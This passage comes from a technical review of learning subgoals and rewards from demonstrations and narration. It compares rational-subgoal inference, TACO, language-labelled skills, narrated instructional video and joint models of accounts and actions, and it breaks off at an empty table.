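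- one for starting a step at a cell where its goal already holds.

This version evaluates each move against the current landmark alone, whereas Luo and colleagues evaluate it against the whole remaining task. The table shows the fewest penalties from each point to the end of the walk, in the order the algorithm fills them in.

| Moves made | Cell | If "take key" is current | If "check door" is current | If "go to shelf" is current |
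|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the row for five moves, she is in cell 5. If "take key" is still the current step, the algorithm can switch to "check door" there, which adds a penalty of 1 for leaving the key step in the wrong cell and leads to no further penalties. Or it can wait, which adds a penalty of 1 because her next move takes her further from the key, and another 1 for the best continuation from cell 6, shown in the row above, for a total of 2. The algorithm keeps the smaller total, 1.

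The entries for the key and the door stay at zero for the first three moves. Following the zeros from the start of the walk assigns "take key" until the fourth move, "check door" until the sixth and "go to shelf" until the end. Placing the key boundary anywhere else lowers the likelihood by a factor of at least nine. With the demonstration alone, boundaries after the first, second, third and fourth moves all had the same likelihood.

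The method relies heavily on its classifiers, and it could not have learned them from a single walk to the door, because any condition that becomes true along the way would fit "take key" equally well. Other demonstrations have to narrow down the possible conditions, and some of Luo and colleagues' did so very directly. In their grid world, 26 of the 52 training tasks were single steps, such as mining wood with an axe already in hand. A one-step demonstration has no internal boundary to find, and its final state is an example of the step's goal.

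### Contrast with wrong descriptions

Luo and colleagues found that training worked better when they replaced $1 - G_o$ with a second network for each step, which estimates whether the step is still to be done. With only one network, the average success rate at planning fell from 99.6 to 75 per cent. But using two networks also allows both to return 1 for every state, in which case changing steps carries no penalty and the boundaries between steps can go anywhere.

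A contrast term discourages this. For each demonstration, the learner also scores randomly chosen wrong descriptions $t'$, and training raises

$$\log \frac{\exp\{\beta\,\mathrm{score}(t)\}}{\sum_{t'} \exp\{\beta\,\mathrm{score}(t')\}},$$

where $t$ is the description that came with the demonstration and the sum covers all the candidates. Networks that return 1 everywhere can't tell "mine gold, then craft boat" from "craft boat, then mine gold", so they do badly on this term.

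In the corridor, the wrong description "go to shelf, take key, check door" incurs at least five penalties, which makes it at least 59,049 times less likely than the right one. "Check door, take key, go to shelf" is also wrong, but it incurs no penalties because the walker passes the key again on her way back. It therefore fits this walk as well as the right description does, and no amount of contrast can distinguish them.

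The contrast also doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns what a person means by a subgoal's name. Luo and colleagues give an example in which the classifier for mining wood requires a tree on the map and an axe in the inventory as well as the wood. A planner can use this classifier equally well, so high planning success doesn't show that the classifier has learned the ordinary meaning.

### Working towards the next event early

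Named events can overlap in ways that a list of segments doesn't show. In Luo and colleagues' example, the description is "mine gold, then craft boat", but the agent first collects wood for the boat, then mines the gold and crafts the boat. The description is still correct because "then" only requires the agent to finish mining the gold before it finishes the boat.

Suppose the wood is one step to the agent's left, the gold is four steps to its right, and the workbench for making boats is two steps beyond the gold. Fetching the wood first takes eight moves, while mining the gold first and going back for the wood takes 16. The rationality score is based on the whole remaining task, so stepping left is the best first move. A method that scored moves by the current subgoal would count that step as a mistake if the subgoal were the gold, or add a new segment for it.

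The boundary between the two events therefore marks when the agent finished mining gold, not when it began work on the boat. No single boundary could mark the start of that work, because the agent does it in two parts, with the gold mining in between. This fits the evidence that people agree more about when actions end than about when they begin. But fitting a separate reward to each segment can cause a problem. The "mine gold" segment includes a trip to the trees, so the inferred reward for mining gold could include a reward for getting wood.

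### Success in Crafting World and Playroom

Luo and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. Crafting World is a grid in which an agent gathers resources and makes things, often with prerequisites. Playroom is a continuous room with obstacles and six objects, including a ball, a bell and a music button, which respond when the robot comes close. Each task had 400 expert demonstrations. After training, each learner received a task description and had to complete the task from a new starting state. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for combinations of steps that appeared in training and for new combinations.

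| Method | Crafting World, seen | Crafting World, new | Playroom, seen | Playroom, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 36.5 | 1.8 | 28.3 | 9.6 |
| Direct copying | 11.2 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| Direct copying with the state machine | 5.2 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 31.5 |
| Rational subgoals | 99.6 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 |

The paper's text attributes the figures of 82.0 and 78.2 to a version of Crafting World with images. This is probably an error, because the copying baseline's scores in that passage are the same as its Playroom scores in the table.

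The result for new combinations in Crafting World is impressive because one of those tasks has 14 steps. But the comparison with IRL is not a fair test of subgoals against rewards, because the rational subgoals method had other advantages. It was given the state machine, while the IRL baseline processed each description with a recurrent network that had to learn what "then" and "or" mean. It could also search through up to 5,000 possibilities with an exact model of the environment before acting, whereas the baseline relied on learned action values.

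The copying baseline with the state machine helps a little in separating these advantages. In Crafting World, the state machine did not help the baseline. In Playroom, the baseline with the state machine did much better than IRL on new combinations, so the form of the description evidently matters there. An IRL method with the same state machine and planner would make a better comparison.

It is also unclear how much the assumption of rational behaviour contributes. In the example with the wood and the gold, a wrong first step adds two moves, or 0.2 in cost. With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the right step is only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ times as probable as the wrong one. Luo and colleagues report similar performance for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 10, which they attribute to near-optimal demonstrations. The modelled agent chooses almost at random when $\alpha = 0.1$. Perhaps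 the model learns mostly from the order of the names and the contrast between descriptions. Training with $\alpha = 0$ would be an easy way to test this.

Once the learner has its classifiers, it can work out which subgoals tend to come before others by checking when each first becomes true. Knowing this order helps when the agent receives only a final goal, such as "craft boat". For goals with four or five subgoals, a search guided by the subgoals and their dependencies reached a 70 per cent success rate after expanding 4,311 possibilities, compared with 19,220 for a search with neither. A search with only the subgoals did worse than one with neither, probably because it spent its time trying subgoals in orders that made no sense.

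The experiments have other limits that matter for human demonstrations. The experts were programs, the environments were deterministic, and every description was complete and correctly ordered. The method can't use a demonstration without a description. Luo and colleagues also don't report boundary accuracy, so there is only indirect evidence that the boundaries are in the right places.

### Alignment scores from TACO

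An older method, *TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018), does have such scores. It pairs demonstrations with "task sketches", ordered lists of step names. TACO learns a policy for each step instead of a goal, and gives each policy an extra action, "stop", that hands over to the next step. The demonstrations never contain this action, so the learner has to infer where it belongs.

Where rational subgoals keep only the best alignment, TACO adds up all of them. Let $F_t(l)$ be the total probability of the first $t$ actions over every alignment in which step $l$ is current at time $t$. Then

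$$F_t(l) = \pi_l(a_t|s_t)\,\big[F_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{stop}|s_t) + F_{t-1}(l)\,\{1-\pi_l(\text{stop}|s_t)\}\big].$$

The two terms in the square brackets cover the two ways the agent can be in step $l$. It has either just finished the previous step or was already in step $l$ and stayed there. At the end of the recording, $F$ for the last step is the likelihood of the whole demonstration and its sketch, which training increases. When a step's policy predicts an action poorly, that action is reassigned to the neighbouring steps, so training the policies also moves the boundaries between steps.

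Shiarlis and colleagues compared this with doing the two jobs separately, first aligning names and actions with a technique from speech recognition and then copying each segment. The table shows the percentage of time steps that received the correct name.

| Method | Visiting coloured points | Crafting | Robot arm on a keypad | Keypad, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 95.3 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
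| Separate alignment, feedforward network | 89.0 | 41.4 | 90.1 | 84.6 |
| Separate alignment, recurrent network | 80.0 | 57.1 | 93.4 | 48.8 |
| Policies trained on the true segments | 94.6 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 98.2 |

An appendix lists TACO's keypad score as 98.9 instead of 99.8, which doesn't change the ranking. A keypad recording lasts about 200 steps for four digits, so either score means only a step or two in the wrong segment. Some of this accuracy may be easy to reach. If each digit takes about as long to press, cutting the recording into four equal parts would also score fairly well, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

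The separate methods aligned more than 90 per cent of the keypad steps correctly but completed none of the keypad tasks. Shiarlis and colleagues attribute a similar failure in the navigation task to the states just before and after a boundary, which look alike but require different actions. A few misaligned steps are enough to train a policy to head for the wrong place at the boundary.

These scores are the most direct in this line of work because the experimenters knew what the demonstrators were doing. On the keypad, a controller moved the arm to each digit on the list in turn, so the named steps matched the goals by construction. The experiment tests whether a learner can find the boundaries between steps when steps and goals match.

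TACO's policies depend only on the current state. In the gold and boat example, the "mine gold" policy would therefore learn to visit the trees from demonstrations in which a boat came next, and would then visit them even when nobody wanted a boat.

### Skills with names in ordinary language

Writing a list of steps for every demonstration takes time, and a fixed list of names can't cover everything people do in a kitchen. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) addresses both problems using ALFRED, a set of simulated households with human-written instructions. The method learns mostly from demonstrations without instructions, and infers the missing instructions.

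The model has two parts. A controller takes a goal, such as "put a hot apple on the table", and writes a sequence of instructions in English. An executor takes one instruction at a time and produces actions until it chooses to stop. Both started as a language model that had already learned from a large body of text. Training repeats three steps:

1. With the instructions held fixed, a dynamic program finds the most probable boundaries under the current executor. Its running time grows with the square of the number of actions.
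2. With the boundaries held fixed, a separate network writes an instruction for each segment of the unannotated demonstrations, based on the goal and the actions in that segment and the next.
3. With both held fixed, the controller and executor learn from the resulting pairs.

Because the executor is still untrained in the first round, Sharma and colleagues set the initial boundaries by fitting a three-state hidden Markov model to the actions alone and placing a boundary wherever the state changed. These boundaries were 87.9 per cent accurate, measured action by action against ALFRED's own segmentation.

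That is the only segmentation score they report, and it was measured before the method had used any words. It may also overstate how well the method finds boundaries. If accuracy means correctly judging whether each action begins a new step, marking no boundaries at all would also score well. The average demonstration has about 50 actions, and one that Sharma and colleagues show in full has ten segments. In a demonstration with 50 actions and ten segments, marking no boundaries would be correct at 40 of the 49 gaps between actions, or 82 per cent.

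Better evidence about the final boundaries comes from what happened when the researchers supplied the true ones. They measured how often the executor reproduced the exact actions of a step, ignoring the choice of object on the screen:

| Training | Steps reproduced exactly (%) |
|---|---|
| 10% of demonstrations annotated | 56 |
| All demonstrations annotated | 58 |
| True boundaries supplied | 65 |
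| 10% annotated, the rest left out | 52 |
| 10% annotated, no earlier training on text | 49 |

Annotating the other 90 per cent of the demonstrations added two points, while correct boundaries added at least seven. Misplaced boundaries therefore seem to have limited the method more than missing descriptions did. This is encouraging for anyone with many demonstrations and few descriptions, although the ones used here were tidier than ordinary instructions. Sharma and colleagues replaced detailed directions ("turn right at the fridge") with phrases such as "find the apple", and took the object names from the plans that had generated the demonstrations.

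Segmentation mattered mainly because the demonstrations were long. About 80 per cent of the actions in ALFRED are navigation. When the researchers replaced each walk with a single "teleport" action, the average demonstration shrank from 50 actions to nine. On these shorter demonstrations, the method reproduced 55.6 per cent of steps, compared with 56.7 per cent for a hierarchical model that never aligned actions with instructions and 53.6 per cent for a model with no hierarchy.

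The method trained on 10 per cent of the annotations completed no full tasks, because it could not navigate unfamiliar rooms. It completed 16.1 per cent of them with a navigation system from another project, and 40.4 per cent with a planner that had access to the true layout.

The method learns policies rather than rewards, so it has the usual weakness of imitation. The executor may have learned which actions usually follow "heat the apple", but neither it nor the controller has a test for whether the apple is hot. When Sharma and colleagues instructed the controller to clean a bowl and then slice it, it generated a fluent plan for cutting the bowl with a knife. Given a rational subgoal for "sliced bowl", a planner could at least search for a way to achieve it and find none.

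### Language models and robot recordings

Later work relies more on large language models. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) give a language model the goal and a written list of the actions, without images, and ask it to divide the list into labelled pieces of at most five actions. In one household example, it divides 44 actions into 13 pieces. A second model then merges neighbouring pieces into reusable skills, favouring skills that give a short description of the data.

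The second model can only remove boundaries, which greatly reduces the number of segmentations to consider. However, it can't restore a boundary that the language model missed, which is partly why Fu and colleagues ask for short pieces. They use language only to help find the skills, and the merged skills don't need names.

The order of steps in a demonstration can help an agent learn even without instructions. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, reward an agent according to the probability that it has covered the frames of a demonstration video in the right order. An agent rewarded only for matching individual frames can do well while skipping a stage. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the ordered reward produced an average normalised return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. However, this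 method rewards the agent for imitating a video and doesn't infer what the demonstrator wanted. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) instead trains a robot to represent states, goals and instructions in a common form, so that it can combine familiar steps into longer tasks.

The closest recent relative of TACO is *Cortex* (2026), a system for robots that carry out long tasks such as washing a beaker. For its real-world recordings, it assumes an ordered list of step names and uses dynamic programming to choose the boundaries $b_1 < \dots < b_{K-1}$ that minimise

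$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ E_k + \lambda_d \left(\frac{b_k - b_{k-1}}{T} - \rho_k\right)^2 \right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lambda_m\, m_{b_k}.$$

$E_k$ measures how much the frames in segment $k$ differ from the typical look and movement of that step. The second term penalises a step that takes up more or less than its expected share $\rho_k$ of the recording length $T$. The third penalises movement $m_{b_k}$ at a boundary, since robots tend to pause between steps.

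This formula contains no goal or policy and finds stretches that look like the named step and last about as long as usual. If the corridor walker stopped at cell 3 to answer her phone, the formula could place the boundary at that pause instead of at the key. A vision-language model first proposes rough boundaries for some reference recordings, although the developers describe the procedure as free of annotation. The developers then use the segments to train robot policies, so the same doubt applies to them as to other segments tested only by task success.

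Other systems take their boundaries from the robot's own movements. *AC-VLA* (2026) has a language model split an instruction into ordered steps, then pairs the steps with segments of the robot's recorded movement. *NS-VLA* (2026) uses the gripper, counting a grasp as real if the gripper stays closed for at least 30 frames. It then matches these grasps one-to-one with the clauses of the instruction that call for a grasp. If the number of grasps differs from the number of clauses, it keeps the original undivided instruction.

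This rule lets *NS-VLA* treat a demonstration as evidence against its description, which rational subgoals and TACO cannot do. The check is crude, since a robot that picks up the wrong cup still makes the right number of grasps. In the published test, all 50 demonstrations matched their instructions, so there were no mismatches to detect.

Some projects avoid the alignment problem by annotating every segment. *AIRoA-0* (2026) has 16,151 hours of two-handed demonstrations in 10.65 million segments, each with its own instruction. Segments average about five and a half seconds, which suits "remove the first mop pad" better than "clean the vacuum". On a much smaller scale, *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) marked the first and last frame of every step by hand, then ran automatic checks for gaps and overlaps. Those checks can catch a missing segment but not a misplaced boundary.

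*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) relies least on recorded actions, learning to predict subgoals from video and instructions alone. Its largest version uses 310,000 clips. Leaving out actions makes far more data usable, but it removes the evidence a rationality score depends on, which is what the agent did when it could have acted differently.

*Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) reverses the usual order by first detecting keyframes in the demonstration and then having GPT-4o write an instruction for each one, based on the frame and the original instruction for the whole task. Such instructions may train a robot well, but they are bound to match the boundaries, which were set first, so they can't serve as independent evidence of where one event ended and the next began.

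## Learning from narrated activity

Rational subgoals and TACO learn from complete, correctly ordered lists of step names. Narration can skip steps or mention them out of order, but the timing of each remark is evidence of when an event happened.

Most research on narration uses instructional videos from YouTube, where presenters explain a task as they do it. Speech recognition software can transcribe these videos and add time stamps, so researchers can collect narration with little effort.

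### Segmenting the CrossTask videos

The main part of CrossTask, a dataset by Zhukov and colleagues, has 2,700 videos of 18 tasks, such as making a latte. Each task's steps, and their usual order, come from an article on the website WikiHow, but presenters may skip, repeat or reorder them. The dataset also labels when each step happens, and researchers can hold back these labels for testing. The videos are 72 per cent "background", which is time when none of the listed steps is happening, for example because the presenter is thanking viewers.

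Fried, Alayrac and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration*, used CrossTask to measure how much order and narration each help. Their model divides a video into regions and labels each one as a step or as background. If region $k$ has label $r_k$ and lasts $d_k$ seconds, and $x_t$ is a list of 300 numbers summarising the movement, objects and sounds in second $t$, the probability of a segmented video is

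$$P(x,r,d) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(r_k|r_{k-1})\,P(d_k|r_k) \prod_{t \in k} P(x_t|r_k).$$

The three factors represent which step tends to follow which, how long each step usually lasts, and what it usually looks and sounds like. The model is called semi-Markov because it includes durations. Unlike in HIQL, the chance of switching steps can change as a step goes on. Training adds up the probability given by the three factors over every possible segmentation, as TACO does over alignments, and adjusts the model to raise the total.

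The researchers could add either of two constraints:

- The order constraint makes the model use every step once, in the usual order, with optional background in between. It applies in both training and testing.
- The narration constraint limits each step to a window of time. An algorithm finds the windows by comparing the step's name with the words in the transcript. The constraint applies only in training, so the finished model can segment a video without its transcript.

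These constraints overlap slightly. The algorithm that finds the windows also assumes the usual order, so the "narration only" condition includes some information about order.

### Order and narration together

Step-label accuracy is the percentage of seconds within real steps that the model labels correctly. For step recall, the model picks one moment for each step, and the score is the percentage of these moments that fall inside the real step. The table also shows accuracy over all seconds, including background.

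| Training | Step-label accuracy | Step recall | Accuracy over all seconds | Time marked as background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint | 28.8 | 10.6 | 31.8 | 31 |
| Order only | 8.3 | 7.3 | 55.5 | 71 |
| Narration only | 9.6 | 8.5 | 65.7 | 85 |
| Order and narration | 15.9 | 17.2 | 61.2 | 74 |
| Equal steps in the usual order, ignoring the video | 8.1 | 12.2 | 55.6 | 73 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 49.4 | 28.7 | 60.5 | 52 |

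Adding the narration constraint to the order constraint roughly doubles both step scores. With order alone, the model does no better than a baseline that ignores the video and gives every step the same length. With narration alone, the model doesn't have to include every step, so it marks too much of the video as background. Using both works well because the model must include every step and the narration indicates roughly when each one occurs.

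The unconstrained model's 28.8 per cent is the highest figure without labels, but it isn't comparable with the others. Fried and colleagues used the correct labels to match this model's unnamed states to names in whichever way gave the best accuracy, which they didn't do for the constrained models. The unconstrained model also marked only 31 per cent of the time as background. Labelling more of the video as steps can raise step-label accuracy, because that measure counts only the seconds when a real step is happening and ignores mistakes elsewhere. Over all seconds, the model's accuracy was less than half the 71.9 per cent that labelling everything as background would have scored.

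The unconstrained model failed partly because two different steps in one kitchen often look more alike than the same step in two kitchens. Its states therefore captured differences between videos rather than between steps. Subgoal methods applied to raw images could have a similar problem, since a change of room might look like a change of goal.

Even with both constraints, the model mislabels about five of every six seconds of real steps. When the researchers trained on only 30 videos per task, step-label accuracy fell to 5.6 per cent and recall to 14.2 per cent. Part of the problem is the order constraint, which cannot represent a presenter who performs steps in an unusual order or repeats one.

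Narration helps a model locate a step more than it helps identify where the step starts and ends. In the version of Zhukov and colleagues' model that Fried and colleagues adapted for comparison, adding narration to step order raised recall from 2.8 to 24.5 per cent. But the model marked 97 per cent of the video time as background, and its step-label accuracy was 1.8 per cent. It often found a moment within a step but missed nearly all of the step's duration.

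Including explicit step durations did not help much either. The model with both constraints did slightly better without them, with a step-label accuracy of 17.0 per cent and a recall of 20.0 per cent.

Fried and colleagues also gave the model the words spoken within about two seconds of each moment. This raised recall from 17.2 to 21.9 per cent when the model had both constraints, but only from 7.3 to 8.5 per cent when it had order alone. Most of the benefit of narration in these experiments therefore came from matching the transcript to step names beforehand.

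### Rewards from narrated demonstrations

A robot learning from segmented video still needs a goal to pursue. Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018), in *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, used narration to learn rewards. Their demonstrators wore head-mounted cameras and microphones and described each action while doing it, with sentences such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle." Each video lasted three to five minutes and contained 14 to 30 short activities. The researchers collected two hours of video but used only about ten minutes, which showed people picking things up and putting them down.

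The method has four steps:

1. It places a boundary wherever one sentence gives way to a different one, so each activity has one sentence.
2. It splits the sentence into two objects and a relation, such as "orange", "bowl" and "in". Existing object detectors find the objects in the image.
3. It trains a network to score how well the objects' positions fit the relation. The last few frames of an activity should score higher than the first few.
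4. It converts the score into a reward of 0 or 1, which a simulated robot arm uses to learn the task by practice.

If $S(k)$ is the score of frame $k$, step 3 amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{k \in \text{last}} \; \sum_{m \in \text{first}} \max\{0,\; S(m) - S(k)\}.$$

The version above follows the paper's text. The published formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would train the detector to score the starting positions higher.

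Frames from the same activity show the same objects and differ only in how they are arranged. In ordinary photographs, an orange and a bowl usually appear in a few familiar arrangements, so a detector can learn to recognise the pair and ignore the relation. The researchers tested this with 100 simulated images for each of four relations, half of them correct examples. A detector trained on photographs averaged 51 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Further training on 14 narrated demonstrations raised this to 92 per cent. The largest gains were for "behind", "left" and "right". For "in", accuracy rose from 89 to 95 per cent.

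The robot then learned to put objects into containers. Given the objects' positions as input, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time with the learned reward and 96 per cent with a hand-written reward. With unfamiliar objects, those rates fell to 50 and 78 per cent, so small errors in the learned reward mattered much more when the robot had to generalise. Given images as input, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time with either reward.

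These results show that a robot can learn from the detector's reward, but they give little evidence of how much narration contributed. The task used the relation that narration had improved least, and the researchers did not train a robot with the original detector for comparison. The robot also needed more than a reward of 0 or 1. In simulation, Tung and colleagues generated many arrangements of the objects, chose the one that the detector scored highest, and gave the robot extra reward for getting closer to it.

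The method also depends on narrators speaking at the right time. Most activities last roughly ten seconds, so a sentence spoken five seconds late would put half of one activity in the next one's segment. The "last frames" might then show the cup back in someone's hand.

### How far speech strays from action

Presenters of ordinary instructional videos are much less careful than Tung and colleagues' demonstrators. Fried and colleagues give the example "let the milk cool before pouring it", which mentions pouring well before it happens, so an algorithm that searches for the word "pour" would place the step too early.

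The usual figures for these errors come from HowTo100M, a collection of 1.22 million instructional videos, and are now several years old. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier measurement in which only 30 per cent of narrations matched anything visible, and only 15 per cent of all narrations also had the right start and end times. About half of the narrations that matched were therefore mistimed.

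*What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) cites another estimate, that about 50 per cent of clips don't show what the speaker is describing. Some of this speech is greetings or opinions. Other remarks sound like steps but describe actions that aren't shown, as when a presenter grates cheese by hand and mentions that a food processor would also work. In a new test, seven people judged each clip, and the researchers kept those on which at least five agreed. The narrated action was visible in 3,352 of these clips and missing from 2,916.

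The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The 30 per cent figure came from the looser test, which should have found more matches, because a remark like "Look at these fresh tomatoes" can match the picture without describing an action. The samples probably differed. By either estimate, an analyst can't treat every remark as an event.

The irrelevant speech is hard to filter out because it often mentions the right objects. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a classifier that used only the words scored 63.2, and one that checked whether the mentioned objects were visible scored 52.5. The detector from *What You Say Is What You Show*, which learned to compare speech with video, scored 76.2.

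Timing is much more accurate when people narrate a recording afterwards. For Ego4D, which contains 3,670 hours of first-person video, annotators paused the video to write down the camera wearer's actions. Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023), in *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?*, checked a small sample by hand and found average errors of 0.6 seconds for the start of an action and 0.9 seconds for the end. They used the time of the next narration as the end, so a long pause between actions would increase the end error.

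Narrations can be well timed and still name the wrong action. Plizzari and colleagues found that annotators often confused "put" with "drop", a difference that matters for inferring goals because people usually put things down on purpose and drop them by accident. The annotators also had to infer the actor's goal from the video, much as an IRL algorithm infers it from the record, whereas someone narrating her own work knows why she is doing it. Pausing to narrate therefore improves the timing but loses the actor's knowledge of her own goals.

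### Alignment in 2025 and 2026

Newer language models can clean up a transcript and combine it with the images, but presenters still talk about steps before or after showing them. For *DenseStep2M*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only videos that were instructional for at least 75 per cent of their running time. A vision-language model proposed timed steps for each part of a video, and a text-only language model then corrected them using the whole transcript. Ge and colleagues added the correction stage partly because times based on the images were often less accurate than those based on the text.

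The text-only model can keep a step that the presenter never mentioned if the step fits the rest of the transcript. This is sensible for a training set, but, like LOKI, the model can favour the usual procedure over what a particular presenter did.

The resulting dataset has 1.9 million steps, an average of 19 per video. In a separate test set of slightly shorter videos, people marked an average of 11 steps per video. The automatic steps are therefore probably finer than the ones people would choose, although the two sets contain different videos.

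Granularity is also a problem when people name the steps. *HiERO* (2025) groups similar moments in first-person video and matches the groups to named steps, without training on step labels. Many of its failures involved steps that the annotators could reasonably have divided more finely or more coarsely. A successor, *HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge* (2026), came second in a competition to find named steps in Ego4D videos. One addition it tested requires the steps to appear in order, as Fried and colleagues' constraint does.

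The clearest recent evidence that timing matters comes from *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026). It recorded people asking for changes to a web page while pointing with the cursor, using phrases such as "move this below that". It then tested how well 17 models could turn each recording into explicit instructions. The best model scored 49.1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 scored 48.9. Shifting the sound out of step with the picture lowered scores by up to 13.7 points. Adding time stamps raised scores by up to 15 points for models that received still frames and a transcript.

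*Listening with the Eyes* (2026) found something similar with speech and gestures in first-person video. Removing word timestamps lowered accuracy in identifying when an event happened by 4.6 points in one set of results and 14.0 in another. Rough timing therefore still helps current models, even though the text alone contains much of the information.

The *Omni2Web* recordings also show why an event and a goal can differ. Speakers changed their minds, and their later requests cancelled 2,525 of the 13,907 steps, or 18 per cent. Han and colleagues counted the cancelled steps when they scored the recovered instructions but not when they scored the finished page. If a speaker asked for a blue heading and then had it changed back, an accurate account of events would include both steps. A reward inferred from the first segment alone would favour blue headings, which the speaker had rejected.

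### From narrated video to rewards

Most of this work does not infer rewards in the IRL sense. CrossTask contains only images and sound, with no rewards or record of primitive actions. Fried and colleagues' model can learn what pouring milk looks like, but it cannot determine whether a presenter with a different goal would have acted differently. Tung and colleagues do recover a reward, but they infer it from changes in the scene rather than from the choices that caused them. If a demonstrator knocked over a spoon while placing the cup, a more general detector trained in the same way could treat the fallen spoon as part of the goal.

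The methods for handling time transfer more easily. An analyst can multiply the likelihood of the actions by the probability of hearing each remark when it came. In the corridor, the actions alone don't reveal whether the walker took the key on her way out, after four moves, or on her way back, after eight. Suppose she says "I'll just get the key" after three moves. Assume that half of such remarks come within two moves of the event, spread evenly over those five moments, and that the rest could come at any of the walk's 11 moments. The odds in favour of the outward visit are then

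$$\frac{0.5/5 + 0.5/11}{0.5/11} = 3.2.$$

About half of the remarks in HowTo100M that referred to something visible were well timed. If 95 per cent of remarks were well timed, the odds would be about 43 to one. Loosely timed narration can therefore settle a question that the actions don't resolve, but a single remark is weak evidence. An analyst who assumed careful timing would be far too confident.

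The calculation also assumes that the remark refers to something she did. She might have made the remark and then walked past the key. The analyst could allow for this by adding a third explanation in which she never takes the key, but would then need to estimate how often people mention things they don't do. Figures from cooking videos may be a poor guide because presenters, unlike a person operating a robot, are entertaining an audience.

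Methods built for video can also discard the speech that is most useful for inferring rewards. *SurgOnAir* (He and colleagues, 2026), a system for live commentary on surgery, uses a language model to sort surgeons' sentences into actions, explanations and interactions. It trains only on the actions, because the other sentences don't correspond directly to the images. This makes sense for commentary, but it could exclude a remark like "I'm staying well away from the artery", which describes a preference that applies to the whole operation rather than to an event with its own start and end.

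An IRL method could use that sentence to select the features that the reward depends on. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this for robots, using language to specify the features in a weighted reward and demonstrations to estimate the weights. The surgeon's remark would add distance from the artery as a feature, and her recorded movements would show how far she was willing to detour to keep that distance.

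## Whether demonstrations and accounts can correct each other

The path of a surgeon's instrument and her remark about the artery complement each other when both are reliable. But people misremember events, leave things out and make mistakes while acting, so an analyst with both signals needs a way to decide which to trust when they disagree.

### A joint model

Let $G$ be the sequence of goals, $b$ the boundaries between them, $D$ the demonstration and $A$ the account. If the demonstration and the account are related only through the goals and boundaries, Bayes' rule gives

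$$P(G,b|D,A) \propto P(D|G,b)\,P(A|G,b)\,P(G,b).$$

The first factor is the demonstration likelihood from earlier sections. The second is the probability that someone would give this account of those goals, allowing for goals they might omit, invent or put in a different order. The third is the prior, which can penalise extra segments.

Rational subgoals and TACO assume their descriptions are correct. In this formula, that means setting the second factor to zero for every sequence of goals that doesn't match the description, so no demonstration can overrule it. If an analyst allows for even a small chance that the description is wrong, demonstrations can change her conclusion.

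### The corridor with true and false accounts

If the prior halves with each extra segment, the demonstration alone leaves odds of two to one for "door, shelf" over "key, door, shelf".

The true account is "she took the key, checked the door and went to the shelf." If a speaker would give this account with probability 0.6 when the walker had all three goals and 0.05 when she wanted only the door and the shelf, it favours the longer sequence by 12 to one. Combined with the demonstration, the odds are six to one that the key was a subgoal. The demonstration still helps with the timing, because it shows her at the key's cell only twice, and the order of the account points to the first visit.

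Suppose the speaker says instead that she took the key, checked the door and went to a window at cell 10. If the analyst attributes the four return moves to the window goal, each is a step away from the goal, and the moves are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ times less likely than if the goal were the shelf. A speaker might give this report with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.01 if she had gone to the shelf. The report alone gives odds of 60 to one for the window, but the combined odds are still about 109 to one for the shelf, so the demonstration corrects the account.

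This correction can easily fail if the speaker inserts the window before the shelf but keeps the shelf in her account. The model can then assign a single return move to the window and treat it as a slip. This reduces the odds of the window trip by a factor of only nine, or 18 with the prior's penalty for the extra segment. If the report favours the window trip by 60 to one, the combined odds still favour it by about three to one, although the walker never went beyond cell 6. The analyst can prevent this by requiring the walker to reach each goal before she starts on the next.

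A third speaker swaps two events, saying "she checked the door, took the key and went to the shelf." As before, the walk fits this account as well as it fits the true one. A demonstration can correct an account only where the competing goals predict different actions or recorded states, which is also the condition for a boundary to be visible. If the record also showed when she grasped the key, it could correct the order.

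### Instructions and actions in a maze

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a joint model for inferring final goals and compared it with human judgement in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In their grid world, a human and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. The human begins by giving an instruction, such as a request to unlock the blue door.

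For each gem, the model plans the best joint route and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. GPT-3 then estimates how probable the instruction would be if the human wanted to communicate those actions. The model multiplies this estimate by the Boltzmann probability of every recorded move.

In one maze, the human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door. Asking for the blue door therefore makes the blue and yellow gems more likely goals, and later moves can distinguish between them. The researchers showed 20 such sequences to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

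| | Before any moves | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
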